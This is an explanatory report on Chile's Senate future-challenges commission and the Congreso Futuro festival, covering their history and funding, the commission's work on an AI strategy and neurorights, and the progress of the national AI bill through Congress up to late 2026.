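# Chile's Senate Commission on Future Challenges and the Congreso Futuro Festival: Their Part in the Country's AI Debate

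## What are the Senate's future commission and Congreso Futuro, and how are they connected?

The Comisión de Desafíos del Futuro, Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación (Commission on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation) is a permanent committee of five members of Chile's Senate. It works on science and technology bills, including the national bill on artificial intelligence (AI), and brings experts together on subjects where no bill exists yet. Congreso Futuro is a free public festival, now held every January, where scientists, philosophers and writers give talks in Santiago and in regional cities. "Congreso" here means a conference.

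The commission and the festival both go back to an event in 2011. Guido Girardi, a physician who was then a senator for the centre-left Party for Democracy, promoted them. The commission is a state body, while a private non-profit, the Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, runs the festival. Girardi, who left the Senate in March 2022, is the foundation's executive vice-president.

### What the commission can and cannot do

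Chile's Congress has two chambers, a Senate of 50 members and a Chamber of Deputies of 155, and a bill normally has to pass both. Commissions do most of the detailed work. When a bill on technology reaches the Senate, the commission invites ministers, academics and companies to give their views, then votes on whether Chile should legislate on the matter, which Chileans call approval in general. The whole Senate then votes on the same question. If it agrees, senators and the government submit amendments by a deadline, the commission goes through the articles one by one, and the whole Senate accepts, changes or rejects the commission's recommended text.

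The bill that created Chile's science ministry entered the Senate on 23 January 2017. By 10 July the commission had met on it fifteen times and had reached the article-by-article stage, according to Universidad de Chile's *Proyecto de Ley que crea el Ministerio de Ciencia y Tecnología* (2017). Six months later, Universidad de Chile's *Proyecto de Ley que crea el Ministerio de Ciencia y Tecnología* (2018) reported that the commission had finished, the Senate's education and finance commissions had also reviewed the bill, and the full Senate had passed it. The bill then went to the deputies. The AI bill passed the first of these stages in November 2026, when the commission unanimously approved it in general and sent it to the floor, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026).

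So the commission can shape a law but cannot pass one. The constitution also bars the Senate and its commissions from overseeing the acts of the government, which is the job of the Chamber of Deputies, and it lets only the president propose a bill that creates a new public agency.

The second limit has obstructed the commission's own plans. In June 2022 its chair, Francisco Chahuán, asked the Library of Congress to study France Stratégie, the French government's body for long-range planning, as a possible model for Chile. A panel of experts led by Sergio Bitar, a former minister, then heard from all four living former presidents, military officers, and officials from Finland and the European Union. The work ended in a draft bill for an Agencia de Futuro Estratégico, but the senators could not make a president send it to Congress. Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024)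 describes the whole process. In its foreword, two later chairs, Ximena Rincón and Juan Antonio Coloma, concede that deliberation in the commission was not enough and that the country needed a specialised technical body.

Much of the commission's output is advice of this sort. Its 544-page record of the 2018–2022 term, Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022), covers fifteen expert panels on subjects from space policy and data centres to native fish farming. Five panels proposed national strategies, including one on AI. Three led to bills, including one on neurorights, the proposed legal protections for brain activity and mental privacy.

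The Chamber of Deputies has its own science commission with a confusingly similar name, the Comisión de Futuro, Ciencias, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación. Minsegpres, the ministry that handles the government's business in Congress, lists it among the deputies' committees in its weekly digest, *ISAL N°31 semana del 24 al 28 de noviembre de 2025* (2025). A science bill that starts in the Chamber goes through this commission before it reaches the Senate's.

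### 2011 and 2012

Chile's first National Congress met in July 1811. The presidents of the two chambers, Girardi for the Senate and Patricio Melero for the deputies, marked its bicentennial in late 2011 with a public conference on science, the first Congreso del Futuro. Melero's party, the Independent Democratic Union (UDI), was well to the right of Girardi's. The Chilean Academy of Sciences and the government were partners in the event. Senado de Chile's *Informe Final Congreso del Futuro 2016* gives the occasion as the bicentennial "of the Republic", but Chile had celebrated that in 2010, and the anniversary of Congress fits the date better.

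According to the Senate's 2016 report, the Senate decided to create the commission in 2012 because of the first congress's success. Other accounts give the year as 2011, probably because the idea dates from then. In his introduction to the commission's 2022 book, Girardi says the idea came out of conversations that year with the Academy of Sciences and a group of universities. The commission was at work by January 2013, when its name appeared on the cover of the programme for the second festival, Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *II Congreso del Futuro* (2013).

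Girardi said a decade later that he had wanted such a body because Chile's parties, schools and ministries had developed in the industrial age and could not keep pace with digital technology. The other founding members were Rincón, Chahuán, Carlos Cantero and Jovino Novoa.

The same programme cover also named a third body, the Consejo del Futuro, an advisory council that the Senate set up beside the commission. Its job was to bring legislators together with researchers and technical specialists, so that old laws could catch up with science and new ones could draw on it, and to help organise events and seminars with the commission or other Senate committees. Comisión Desafíos del Futuro lists eight members in 2022, and the 2024 book lists seven, four of them the same people. Both books place the list between the commission's secretaries and its advisers, which suggests that the council is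 a working team.

### The chairs and their parties

Girardi chaired the commission in January 2016 and in the 2018–2022 term. Chahuán, of the centre-right National Renewal, was chair in June 2022. Rincón, a longtime Christian Democrat who had by then joined the centrist party Demócratas, followed in 2023, and Coloma, of the UDI, in 2024. By August 2026 the chair was Rojo Edwards. 24 Horas' *Rojo Edwards cuestiona al Segundo Piso de La Moneda* (2026) describes him as an independent, and El Dínamo's *El ministro no debiese seguir en su puesto* (2026) describes him as a supporter of the government of José Antonio Kast, the right-wing president since March 2026.

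A body that a centre-left senator promoted has therefore continued under chairs from the centre and the right. This is only weak evidence of cross-party support, since the blocs in Chile's Senate share out committee chairs by agreement. Better evidence is that all five members of the 2018–2022 commission signed the neurorights bill and another on digital platforms. They came from five parties: Girardi's own, the Christian Democrats, the Socialists, National Renewal and the UDI. The 2026 vote on the AI bill was also unanimous, with support from senators on the left and right, but it was a vote on whether to have a law, held before any debate over the articles.

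Apart from Girardi, Chahuán has served on the commission most consistently. He was a founding member, was listed as a member in the programme for the January 2014 festival (Senado de Chile, 2013), and was still on the commission ten years later. The commission's chairs have also included senior senators who could have had other committees. Rincón and Coloma had both been president of the Senate before they chaired the commission. Coloma was still presiding over the Senate in August 2023, according to the programme of Congreso Jóvenes Futuro (2023), the festival's edition for teenagers.

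### From the Senate to a foundation

The Senate produced the festival in its first years. The 2013 edition met in the hall of honour of the former Congress building in Santiago. In 2016 the commission still organised the festival, with sponsorship from an educational foundation, Primeras Naciones. The Senate wrote at the time that it had to "professionalise" the work as the event grew.

By early 2022 the Fundación Encuentros del Futuro had an advisory council that included the president of the Academy of Sciences, the head of the state research agency and more than thirty university rectors. The commission listed the council's members near the front of its own book, ahead of its staff, while Girardi was still a senator and the commission's chair, so the two bodies already overlapped before he left the Senate. In August 2023 he opened the youth edition as the foundation's executive vice-president,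 and Rincón represented the commission on the same programme. He had also returned to the commission as an invited speaker for the panel on long-range planning.

The Senate still helps organise the festival. CMM, the mathematical modelling centre at the University of Chile, lists the foundation and the Senate among the organisers of the 2026 edition. In the Maule region, south of Santiago, the commission, the foundation, the Academy and four universities organised the 2025 event, as El Maule Informa reported. Senators also still give the festival official standing. The Senate's president, Paulina Núñez, opened the youth edition in August 2026, and Edwards and Girardi both spoke, according to Senado de Chile's *Congreso Jóvenes Futuro 2026* (2026). Edwards had no part in the festival's origins, so his presence suggests that the festival is tied to his office as well as to its founder.

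### Format and size

The January 2016 festival, the fifth, lasted six days in Santiago, with further events in six regions. In a typical session, a panel of two or three speakers addressed a question, such as whether society would adapt to climate change, and a few guests gave solo keynotes. The 2026 edition, the fifteenth, kept the general plan. It ran for five days from 12 January and, according to Usach's *Congreso Futuro*, took place at the Ceina cultural centre. The programme (Congreso Futuro, 2026) gives each day a theme and divides it into blocks. The first day was about rights and the ideas behind them.

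All the attendance figures come from the organisers or from bodies friendly to them. The Senate counted about 1,200 people attending the first edition in person, then 2,000, 2,300, 3,000 and, in 2016, 5,500. It also logged about 100,000 users of the festival's video player during the week of the 2016 festival, with 93 per cent of viewing sessions coming from inside Chile. Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotional agency, reports more than 65,000 in-person attendees and 120 speakers, three of them Nobel laureates, for the 2026 edition.

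That would be a twelvefold rise in ten years. Some of it surely comes from the festival's spread from six regions to all sixteen by 2025. It is also unclear whether the 65,000 are separate people or admissions, which could count somebody who comes on three days three times. Even allowing generously for these factors, the audience is many times what it was.

### Who pays

Public money pays for part of the festival, through at least one channel and probably two. The documented one is a presidential subsidy, a grant open only to private non-profits. In December 2025 the finance ministry approved 225.2 million pesos (roughly US$250,000) for the 2026 festival, under a contract reproduced in Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba convenio sobre rendición de cuentas de la subvención presidencial* (2025). Of this, 27.4 million was for venue rent. The remaining 197.9 million was for production and broadcasting,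 which the contract lets the foundation pass to a company, Secuoya Chile, on the grounds that the foundation lacks the staff, equipment and technical experience to do the work alone.

Under the grant contract, the foundation must account for the money with original invoices, may not use the grant to pay its directors, must put every talk online, and must return the funds if it breaks the terms. Girardi did not sign the contract. One of the two people who signed for the foundation was Juan Asenjo, who had helped open the 2016 festival as president of the Academy of Sciences.

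The other channel is the Senate's own budget. *Contenido Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos año 2026*, from the government's budget office, Dipres, sets aside 307 million pesos for a Senate programme called "Consejo de Futuro". The programme's stated purpose is to spread knowledge by gathering "the brightest minds of the world" in Chile, which sounds much more like the festival than like an advisory council of seven or eight people. Dipres' *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos año 2026* classes the line as a transfer to the private sector, which also fits the festival better, and its *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos para el año 2026* shows the same amount for 2025, adjusted to 2026 pesos. The budget office names neither the festival nor the foundation as the recipient, so the link is an inference. If it is right, the state's contribution to the 2026 edition was about 532 million pesos, more than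 half of it through the Senate.

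## What did the commission do on AI and neurorights before there was an AI bill?

In March 2019 Chile had neither an AI bill nor a national AI strategy. The commission's senators had asked to hear about recent advances in AI, and that meeting led to a working group of twelve academics. The group was asked to write a document stressing why the country needed a strategy, so its main conclusion was settled before it began. Six months later it produced *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (Comisión Desafíos del Futuro, 2019), subtitled "the urgency of developing a strategy". The copy on the Senate's website is marked as a draft layout still under correction, but the commission reprinted a cleaner text in its 2022 book.

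### The working group

José Rodríguez, an engineer at Universidad Andrés Bello and winner of Chile's national prize for applied science, coordinated the group. Most of the other members were computer scientists and engineers, including the president of the Chilean Society of Computer Science and the head of the Chilean branch of Inria, France's computing research institute. The group also included a mathematician, a neuroscientist and a philosopher. No member held a post in law or economics, although much of the final text is about regulation and jobs.

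The academics compared the AI strategies of eight countries, from the United States and China to Saudi Arabia and India, and then took a draft to outsiders. According to the annex that Comisión Desafíos del Futuro reprinted, an opening event on 28 June led to three larger meetings in the former Congress building:

- On 25 July the group met business associations and technology companies, including Google and Amazon. Some participants wanted the strategy to centre on data, others on research and development.
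- On 8 August it met unions, the banking association and labour agencies. Union representatives feared that AI would eliminate some jobs and make others less secure. The meeting recommended a survey of employment in Chile, to work out whom to retrain and how.
- On 19 August it met ministries, the comptroller's office, the tax service and civil society groups such as Derechos Digitales, which works on digital rights.

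AC3E's *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile* reports that about a hundred experts were involved. That figure presumably includes people who only came to the meetings. AC3E is a research centre where Rodríguez and two other members of the group worked. A wide range of people were consulted for a Senate committee, but the last meeting took place only weeks before publication, which left little time to change the draft.

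### What the report found and proposed

The most useful part of the report is its account of Chilean research, which the authors knew at first hand. They described good work in small, scattered groups, mostly in engineering faculties, and blamed a funding system built for the basic sciences. Of the 268 projects that won postdoctoral grants in the state's 2019 competition, 10 were in the category that included computer science and electrical engineering. AI researchers publish their best work at conferences, where they get an answer within months, but Chile's funding agency gave credit for journal articles and not for conference papers.

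The group was more critical of industry. It named a few companies with their own technology, such as NotCo, which uses AI to design foods. But it found that most start-ups were building applications on tools from IBM, Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and that some applicants for public innovation money used "AI" as little more than a sales label. Chile was spending 0.36 per cent of its GDP on research and development, compared with an average of 2.34 per cent in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that includes Chile. Schools had no general programme on AI, and universities taught little about its ethics.

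The economic forecasts are weaker. The claim that AI could raise Chile's annual growth from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent comes from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. The group also noted that 40 per cent of employed Chileans worked in commerce and manufacturing, where it expected automation to have a severe effect, but it admitted that nobody had the data to measure this.

Its proposals were mostly about how to write a strategy. It recommended that a ministry house the project, with full-time staff and a supervising committee, and the academics suggested themselves for the committee. The work would take 34 weeks: 16 for a national online consultation and its analysis, 10 to settle priorities with the people most affected, and 8 to draft the strategy and estimate the cost of its main actions.

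In the text, the group called for continuous retraining for workers and funding rules that suited AI research. It also wanted national computing infrastructure, since Chile had only small university laboratories, and ways for entrepreneurs to use the state's data. It was firmer on ethics, where it wanted checks for bias, systems whose decisions people could understand, and no data monopolies outside democratic control. It also saw AI as an opportunity for "more flexible" labour rules, an idea that had come up at the August meeting with unions and employers, though it is unclear which side proposed it.

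### From the report to the 2021 policy

Girardi and about twenty scientists handed the report to President Sebastián Piñera in September 2019. In October 2021, the government launched Chile's first National AI Policy, and senators from the commission took part in the ceremony, as Radio Antillanca reported. But Piñera had already ordered a national strategy in August 2019, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), so the dates do not suggest that the report led to the policy. According to the policy itself, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), he ordered the strategy after the science ministry and two others had compared foreign strategies and found more than 30 AI projects under way or in preparation across the Chilean state.

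The commission could still have had some influence before August, because its group had been working since March and had held its first public event in June. The documented link, though, is that the science ministry was putting together a committee of twelve experts when the report arrived, and as a result added two of the academics who had led the drafting. El Mercurio's *Científicos analizan el tsunami cultural que depara la inteligencia artificial* (2019) reported that three of them, Rodríguez, Néstor Becerra and Juan Velásquez, were preparing to attend. In the interview, they asked for money. Rodríguez pointed to France, which was putting €1.5 billion into AI, and Becerra said that Chile would have to provide resources if it wanted results.

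The policy also followed the commission's advice on consultation, though the process took longer than the commission had planned. The ministry counted more than 8,000 participants, but about 5,300 of them attended online seminars, which involved them much less than drafting or commenting would have. Another 209 people and organisations sent detailed comments on the first draft.

On content, the two documents compare as follows.

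| Subject | The commission's report, 2019 | The national policy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 20 years | 10 years, to 2031 |
| Judging AI researchers | Give credit for papers at leading conferences | Propose accreditation criteria that fit how the field works abroad |
| Jobs | Gather data on which jobs AI removes, changes or creates | Strengthen the state's labour observatory and forecast which occupations are most exposed |
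| Opaque systems | Accept a responsibility to regulate AI and make its workings explicit | Issue standards and recommendations on transparency, within flexible rules that avoid over-regulation |

Both texts criticize how researchers are judged, which is the strongest evidence of a link between them. Few civil servants would have thought of this specialist's complaint, though any committee with AI academics on it would probably have raised it. The overlap on jobs and transparency is weaker evidence, since the OECD had adopted principles on both in May 2019 and Chile had signed up to them. The two texts differ most on regulation, where the government chose the softer version.

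In January 2025 the official gazette published a revised policy, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), which Gabriel Boric's government had approved the previous April. It credits a 2019 diagnosis of the "urgency" of having a policy, "backed" by the Senate's commission. This could refer to the commission's report, whose subtitle has similar wording, or equally to the ministries' own study, which the 2021 policy describes before adding that the commission agreed with it. The revised policy's timeline for 2019 lists the ministries' diagnosis but not the commission's report.

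The credit shows that two governments, one of the right and one of the left, regarded the commission as an early supporter, but not that the policy would have been missing or different without the report. The policy's best-known list of priorities, which covers talent, technology, the modernisation of the state and ethics, came from the national innovation council, a separate advisory body, not the commission.

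There is stronger evidence that the commission contributed to the 2024 revision, because the timeline for that year includes the "review and integration" of recommendations from a later commission panel on AI legislation.

### Neurorights: from a proposal to the constitution

On neurorights, the commission's senators wrote the bills as well as giving advice. The idea came from Rafael Yuste, a Spanish neurobiologist at Columbia University who had helped to conceive the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme. In 2017 he and the philosopher Sara Goering led a group of neuroscientists, AI researchers and ethicists who published a warning about neurotechnology in the journal *Nature*. Neurotechnology devices connect directly to the nervous system and range from cochlear implants for deafness to headsets that record brain waves. Yuste also sat on the international advisory council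 of the commission's 2022 book.

Comisión Desafíos del Futuro lists the five rights that Yuste's group wanted the law to recognise:

1. Mental privacy, so that nobody can take or use a person's brain data freely.
2. Personal identity and autonomy.
3. Free will and self-determination.
4. Fair access to technology that improves mental abilities, so that it does not widen inequality.
5. Protection from bias in algorithms and automated decisions.

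The senators' case for acting early drew on medical experiments. In one, researchers in Ohio implanted electrodes in the arm muscles of Bill Kochevar, who was paralysed from the neck down, and connected them to a computer that did the work of his spinal cord, so that he could feed himself and drink. In another, the neurosurgeon Edward Chang used implants to identify the words that volunteers were speaking, with up to 97 per cent accuracy. The senators feared how such tools might be used outside hospitals, for example in a "Google cap" that would read people's thoughts and show them advertising to match.

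Kochevar and Chang's volunteers had agreed to surgery and were cooperating with doctors, and none of this showed that a cap could read an unwilling person's thoughts. The senators had a stronger argument about the market. They noted that medical device rules covered most neurotechnology, but no specific rules covered products sold for other purposes.

Members of the commission proposed two laws, a constitutional reform to set out the principle and an ordinary statute to supply the details. The reform passed first, as Law 21.383 of October 2021. It added a paragraph to the article of the constitution that protects life and physical and mental integrity. The new paragraph requires science and technology to serve people and respect that integrity. It also requires a law that sets the conditions for using technology on people and gives special protection to brain activity and information derived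 from it.

This is much less than Yuste had proposed. The text does not mention neurorights, free will, fair access to enhancement or algorithmic bias. The constitution now protects something close to the first of the five rights and some of the second. It leaves nearly everything practical to a later law, including what counts as valid consent and who enforces it.

That later law was meant to be bill 13.828-19. Its sponsors wanted brain data to be as confidential as information about organ transplants. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it was still not law when the first major case reached the Supreme Court in 2023.

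### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi brought the case himself, after leaving the Senate. He had bought an Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. To use it, he had to open an account and accept the company's terms. Emotiv then stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them with a free licence. He told the court that this exposed his brain data to hacking, resale and uses he had never agreed to. Emotiv answered that he had consented, that it anonymised the data before using them for research, and that it complied with privacy law.

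An appeals court rejected the complaint, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It held that using even anonymous data for research required specific consent, and that consent to a company's general terms was not enough. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The ruling is often described as the first of its kind in the world. The judges relied partly on the new paragraph in the constitution, but also on the older right to privacy and an existing law about research on human beings, so they might well have reached the same result without the reform. The case was also something of a test, since the man who bought the headset and complained about it had been the reform's main promoter in the Senate.

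### The objections

Academics disagree about whether those older laws are enough. Christoph Bublitz, a German legal scholar, argued in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2022 that new rights for the brain are unnecessary and that adding them weakens human rights in general. He thought courts and scholars should instead develop existing protections, above all freedom of thought. Supporters of neurorights reply that lawmakers wrote those protections before anyone could record brain activity at home, and that with an explicit rule, judges don't have to stretch an old one. The Emotiv ruling partly supports both sides, because the judges relied largely on the old rights but could also draw on a recent text on the special care owed to brain data.

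The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. In a sense, all speech, typing and shopping is information that comes from brain activity, so a broad reading of the reform could cover most personal data. The commission's chapter on the bill encourages that reading. It moves from brain implants to ordinary internet platforms, which it describes as algorithms that "decode the human mind" by tracking what people choose to watch. Defenders can reply that constitutions always use broad terms and that the statute would supply the definitions, but this defense holds only if there is a statute.

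Some of the strongest criticism of the neurorights bill came from Chilean doctors and researchers. The psychiatrist Sergio Ruiz and colleagues warned in *Revista Médica de Chile* in 2021 that they feared it would hold back brain research, repeating the mistake of a 2012 law on patients' rights. That law had severely restricted research on people who could not give consent, which held back work on the illnesses those people had. Joseph Fins, an American physician and ethicist, argued in *Neuroethics* in 2022 that people with severe brain injuries may need neurotechnology to communicate at all, and that a law focused on keeping technology out of the brain could leave them worse off.

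The bill's sponsors did not see themselves as opponents of research. The bill's title includes the development of research and neurotechnology, and their chapter praises implants that relieve Parkinson's disease. Their good intentions do not rule out harm, however, since Ruiz's complaint was about the side effects of a law that was also meant to protect patients. Whether the harm occurs will depend on the rules for consent, especially for people who cannot give it.

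### The 2025 panel on the future of work

The commission kept using expert panels after AI bills reached Congress. In 2025 it convened one on the future of work with Congreso Futuro and the foundation, as part of a long-range project called Proyecta Chile 2050. Pablo Egaña coordinated more than 200 participants from universities, public bodies, companies and civil society. They split into four groups, on the labour market, AI, new forms of employment, and relations between unions and employers.

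The panel's summary describes two versions of 2050. In the first, Chile carries on as it is. Machines take over routine jobs, retraining comes too late, and platform workers such as delivery riders remain outside social security. In the second, AI raises productivity, people can retrain throughout their lives, and everyone has a basic level of social protection whatever their contract. The panel plainly wants the second. The two scenarios work better as an argument for reform than as a forecast, because the summary gives no probabilities and includes no case in which some reforms succeed and others fail.

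The recommendations are more specific than those of 2019. They include:

- mass training in generative AI, with priority for public-sector jobs where it could speed up the work most;
- an observatory to track which industries, tasks and skills are at risk;
- company registers of the AI systems used at work, with audits and assessments of their effects;
- a legal guarantee that no worker will be subordinate to an AI system;
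- a basic income floor during unemployment, paid from general taxes;
- collective bargaining that reaches beyond the single company and covers technological change.

The panel recommended only that workers, employers and the state discuss the most divisive question, whether to make dismissal easier or harder as AI spreads. The 2019 group had favoured flexibility. The summary also gives no costs, which is an important omission for a universal income floor.

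Some of its figures need checking before anyone builds policy on them. The panel estimated that 46 per cent of Chilean jobs face a high or medium risk of automation, which describes what machines could do and doesn't predict job losses. One passage gives 76.5 per cent as the share of platform workers without formal employment, down from 90 per cent the year before. Another gives the same figure as the share who issue invoices for their work, a sign of growing formality. The two passages also credit different laws. The panel planned a fuller document, which may correct this.

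The academics working with the commission in 2019 wanted data on which jobs AI was changing, and in 2021 the government promised to strengthen its labour observatory to provide it. Four years later the panel found that Chile still lacked an integrated data system that could show which skills workers would soon need.

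## How has the commission handled the national AI bill?

The AI bill reached the Senate in the second half of 2025, after more than two years in the Chamber of Deputies. It followed the European Union's approach. The government that took office in March 2026 wanted a different approach, and the commission waited for it to send a replacement bill until early November, then approved the existing one in general.

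### The route to the Senate

Eight deputies introduced the first bill, number 15869-19, on 24 April 2023. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a summary of the bill, lists the sponsors as a Socialist, a Communist, a Radical, a Christian Democrat, two members of the populist Partido de la Gente and two independents. None came from the traditional parties of the right. The bill, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), described AI as a source of both economic development and new risks, and was based on the European regulation, which was still in preparation.

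President Boric's government sent Congress its own bill, number 16821-19, on 7 May 2024, with the backing of 11 ministries. By August, Congress had merged the two bills. The House science commission approved the merged bill in May 2025, according to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), science ministry slides that the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS) put online. The House finance commission was due to consider it next, and the full House passed it later that year.

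The bill was much shorter by the time it reached the Senate. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, count 32 permanent articles in the government's original and 18 in the text the Senate received. (The Supreme Court's opinion of June 2024, from Poder Judicial, counts 31 in the original.) The government itself had proposed amendments five times.

### What the government took from the commission

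The commission worked on AI legislation before the government had a bill. In 2023 it convened a technical panel of more than 120 people, including philosophers, journalists, sociologists, engineers and database specialists. Boric's bill, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), opens with a message to Congress that lists this panel as part of the bill's background, along with the work of the House science commission.

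Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's science minister, gave the panel similar credit two months later. In a presentation, she described five subgroups and said the government had taken the work of both chambers into account in the bill and in the revised national policy (Etcheverry, 2024). The government had said the same when it announced the bill (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular*, 2024).

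None of these statements connects the panel to a particular article, ban or duty in the bill. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, its members agreed that a law should cover the basic principles of AI to safeguard rights that Chilean law already recognises. The bill does that, but so would almost any law on AI. The origin of its most distinctive feature, the sorting of AI uses by risk, is better documented. In its message, the government says the bill resembles the European law in this respect, and the deputies had already turned to Europe in April 2023. The panel probably did more to show that experts supported a law than to decide what was in it.

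### What the senators received

The bill takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk and sets progressively lighter rules for those with high, limited or no evident risk. According to CNN Chile, AI systems in education, employment, health and public order would face strict limits and greater obligations.

The banned uses include social scoring, manipulation of behaviour that causes harm, and live biometric recognition at a distance in public places, with narrow exceptions. Social scoring means rating people by their conduct, income or personality in a way that leads to unfair treatment. Boric's message of 2024 gave a fuller list of the practices that worried the government:

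- subliminal techniques, and others that exploit the weaknesses of particular groups;
- systems that could damage people's sexual development, especially that of children and teenagers;
- sorting people by biometric data that reveal sensitive facts about them;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- assessing people's emotions in criminal justice, at borders, at work or in schools.

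On the last of these, the government feared that the systems would make mistakes and that officials or employers could use them to pressure people.

The rules cover Chilean and foreign companies that supply, deploy, import or distribute AI, as long as they are domiciled in Chile. This condition matters because most Chilean start-ups build on foreign technology, as the commission's academics found in 2019. A developer in California with no Chilean domicile would apparently fall outside the law, and its Chilean importer, or the clinic or employer that used its model, would have to comply instead.

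The bill also provides for a supervisor to check compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines. In the version that CCS published in June 2025, this was the Personal Data Protection Agency, which Congress created in 2024. The agency would coordinate with the national cybersecurity agency, and a council of experts would advise the science ministry. Using an existing agency is cheaper than setting up a new one, but it gives that agency a second large, technical job.

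The bill's largest fine is 20,000 UTM. The UTM is a unit of account that Chile uses for taxes and fines and adjusts every month for inflation. In late November 2026 it was worth 72,440 pesos and the dollar 1,017.66 pesos, according to BioBioChile, so the maximum fine was about 1,449 million pesos, or US$1.42 million. That could close a Chilean start-up but would have little effect on a large technology company. The European law's top fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

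The bill also has measures to help companies. The government's 2024 proposal lets public bodies set up controlled testing spaces, usually called sandboxes, where developers can try out a system for a limited time before putting it on the market. Smaller firms get priority access. Developers who keep to the plan they agreed with the authority can be exempt from administrative penalties.

### The criticism that came with it

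The House science commission held the hearings that shaped this text, and the Senate's commission had no part in them. Etcheverry said about 100 experts took part over eight months, for the deputies' bill alone. Amunátegui and colleagues count more than 35 participants in 2023 and 2024, but they may be counting organisations.

Amazon told the deputies that the bill's unacceptable-risk and high-risk categories were too broad and that the bill overlapped with existing laws. The Consejo para la Transparencia, the state body that enforces access to public information, also warned of overlaps and contradictions. Amazon had an obvious commercial interest in a narrower law, so the council's agreement makes the objection about overlap more persuasive. Another complaint was that the bill's definition of AI covered such different systems that the same rules would be too strict for some and too lenient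 for others.

Amunátegui and colleagues, two law professors and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica, took the criticism further in December 2025, when the bill was already in the Senate. Amunátegui had also criticized the bill when it was in the Chamber, calling some of its definitions unnecessary. They think the bill would discourage investment in Chile without effectively protecting anyone's rights. Their main reason is that lawmakers can assign a risk level to a system with one function, such as reading X-rays, but not to a general-purpose model that can both write recipes and assess job applicants. They would drop the risk categories, apply technical standards to how developers build models, and leave the rest to rules for each sector.

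They also point to Europe's difficulties. The first draft of the EU law dates from 2021, before generative AI was in wide use, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models later. The three academics saw talk in late 2025 of delaying parts of the law as a sign of bad design. The EU has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

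The bill partly addresses the technical point by classifying uses of AI rather than models. The general-purpose model would count as high-risk when an employer used it to choose between applicants, but not when somebody asked it for a recipe. However, this leaves the employer responsible for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. Sector rules also have a weakness, because social scoring and mass face recognition do not belong to any one sector.

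There is also a practical argument against copying Europe. The EU already had strong data protection and cybersecurity law to build on, and far more people to enforce it. Amunátegui and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Álvarez and Mena that Chile needs a simpler law, limited to the most important areas and to what the state can supervise.

### The government's change of course

In August 2026, President Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, rejected the bill's approach as "incongruent" and objected that it relied on European legislation centred on risk prevention and prohibitions. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the government would file a substitute amendment to the whole bill within days. The new text would draw on the United States and Singapore, which in the government's view encourage investment and innovation.

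Her criticism of the European model had respectable support, including from the Universidad Católica study. But the study called for a better way of protecting people as well as fewer obstacles to investment, and an amendment designed mainly to attract companies would meet only half of that objection. The United States is also a more complicated example than it may appear. Washington relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, but in 2025 California passed a law for large AI developers that, Amunátegui and colleagues note, covers more than half of the world's most important AI companies.

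Experts soon raised concerns about rights, warning that it would be difficult to reduce bureaucracy without leaving people unprotected, as Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*. They had reason to worry, since Lincolao disliked the European model's prohibitions, among other things. Tax incentives and voluntary standards may produce more and better AI products, but they give no remedy to someone a company or ministry has scored unfairly. A supporter of lighter rules could reply that Chile has passed laws on computer crime, cybersecurity and personal data since 2022, so people would not be defenceless without a long AI law. The strength of that reply depends on which bans the amendment keeps.

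In late September, the government was still preparing the amendment, and Lincolao was in Washington with Chilean members of Congress to learn how other countries handled standards and governance (Corvalán, 2026, *Ministra Lincolao y parlamentarios buscan argumentos en Washington*).

By early November the minister's draft also had opponents inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, Minsegpres and the president's closest advisers, known as the "Segundo Piso" after their floor of the presidential palace.

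The fiscal objection was to a tax break for technology firms, accelerated depreciation of 100 per cent. A company that buys servers normally deducts their cost from its taxable profit over several years. With full accelerated depreciation it can deduct the whole cost at once, so it pays much less tax in the first year and more later, when it has nothing left to deduct. The state therefore receives some of its revenue later than expected. A minister who wanted to attract data centres and other expensive projects could offer this as a direct incentive, but the finance ministry had to cover the gap until the revenue arrived.

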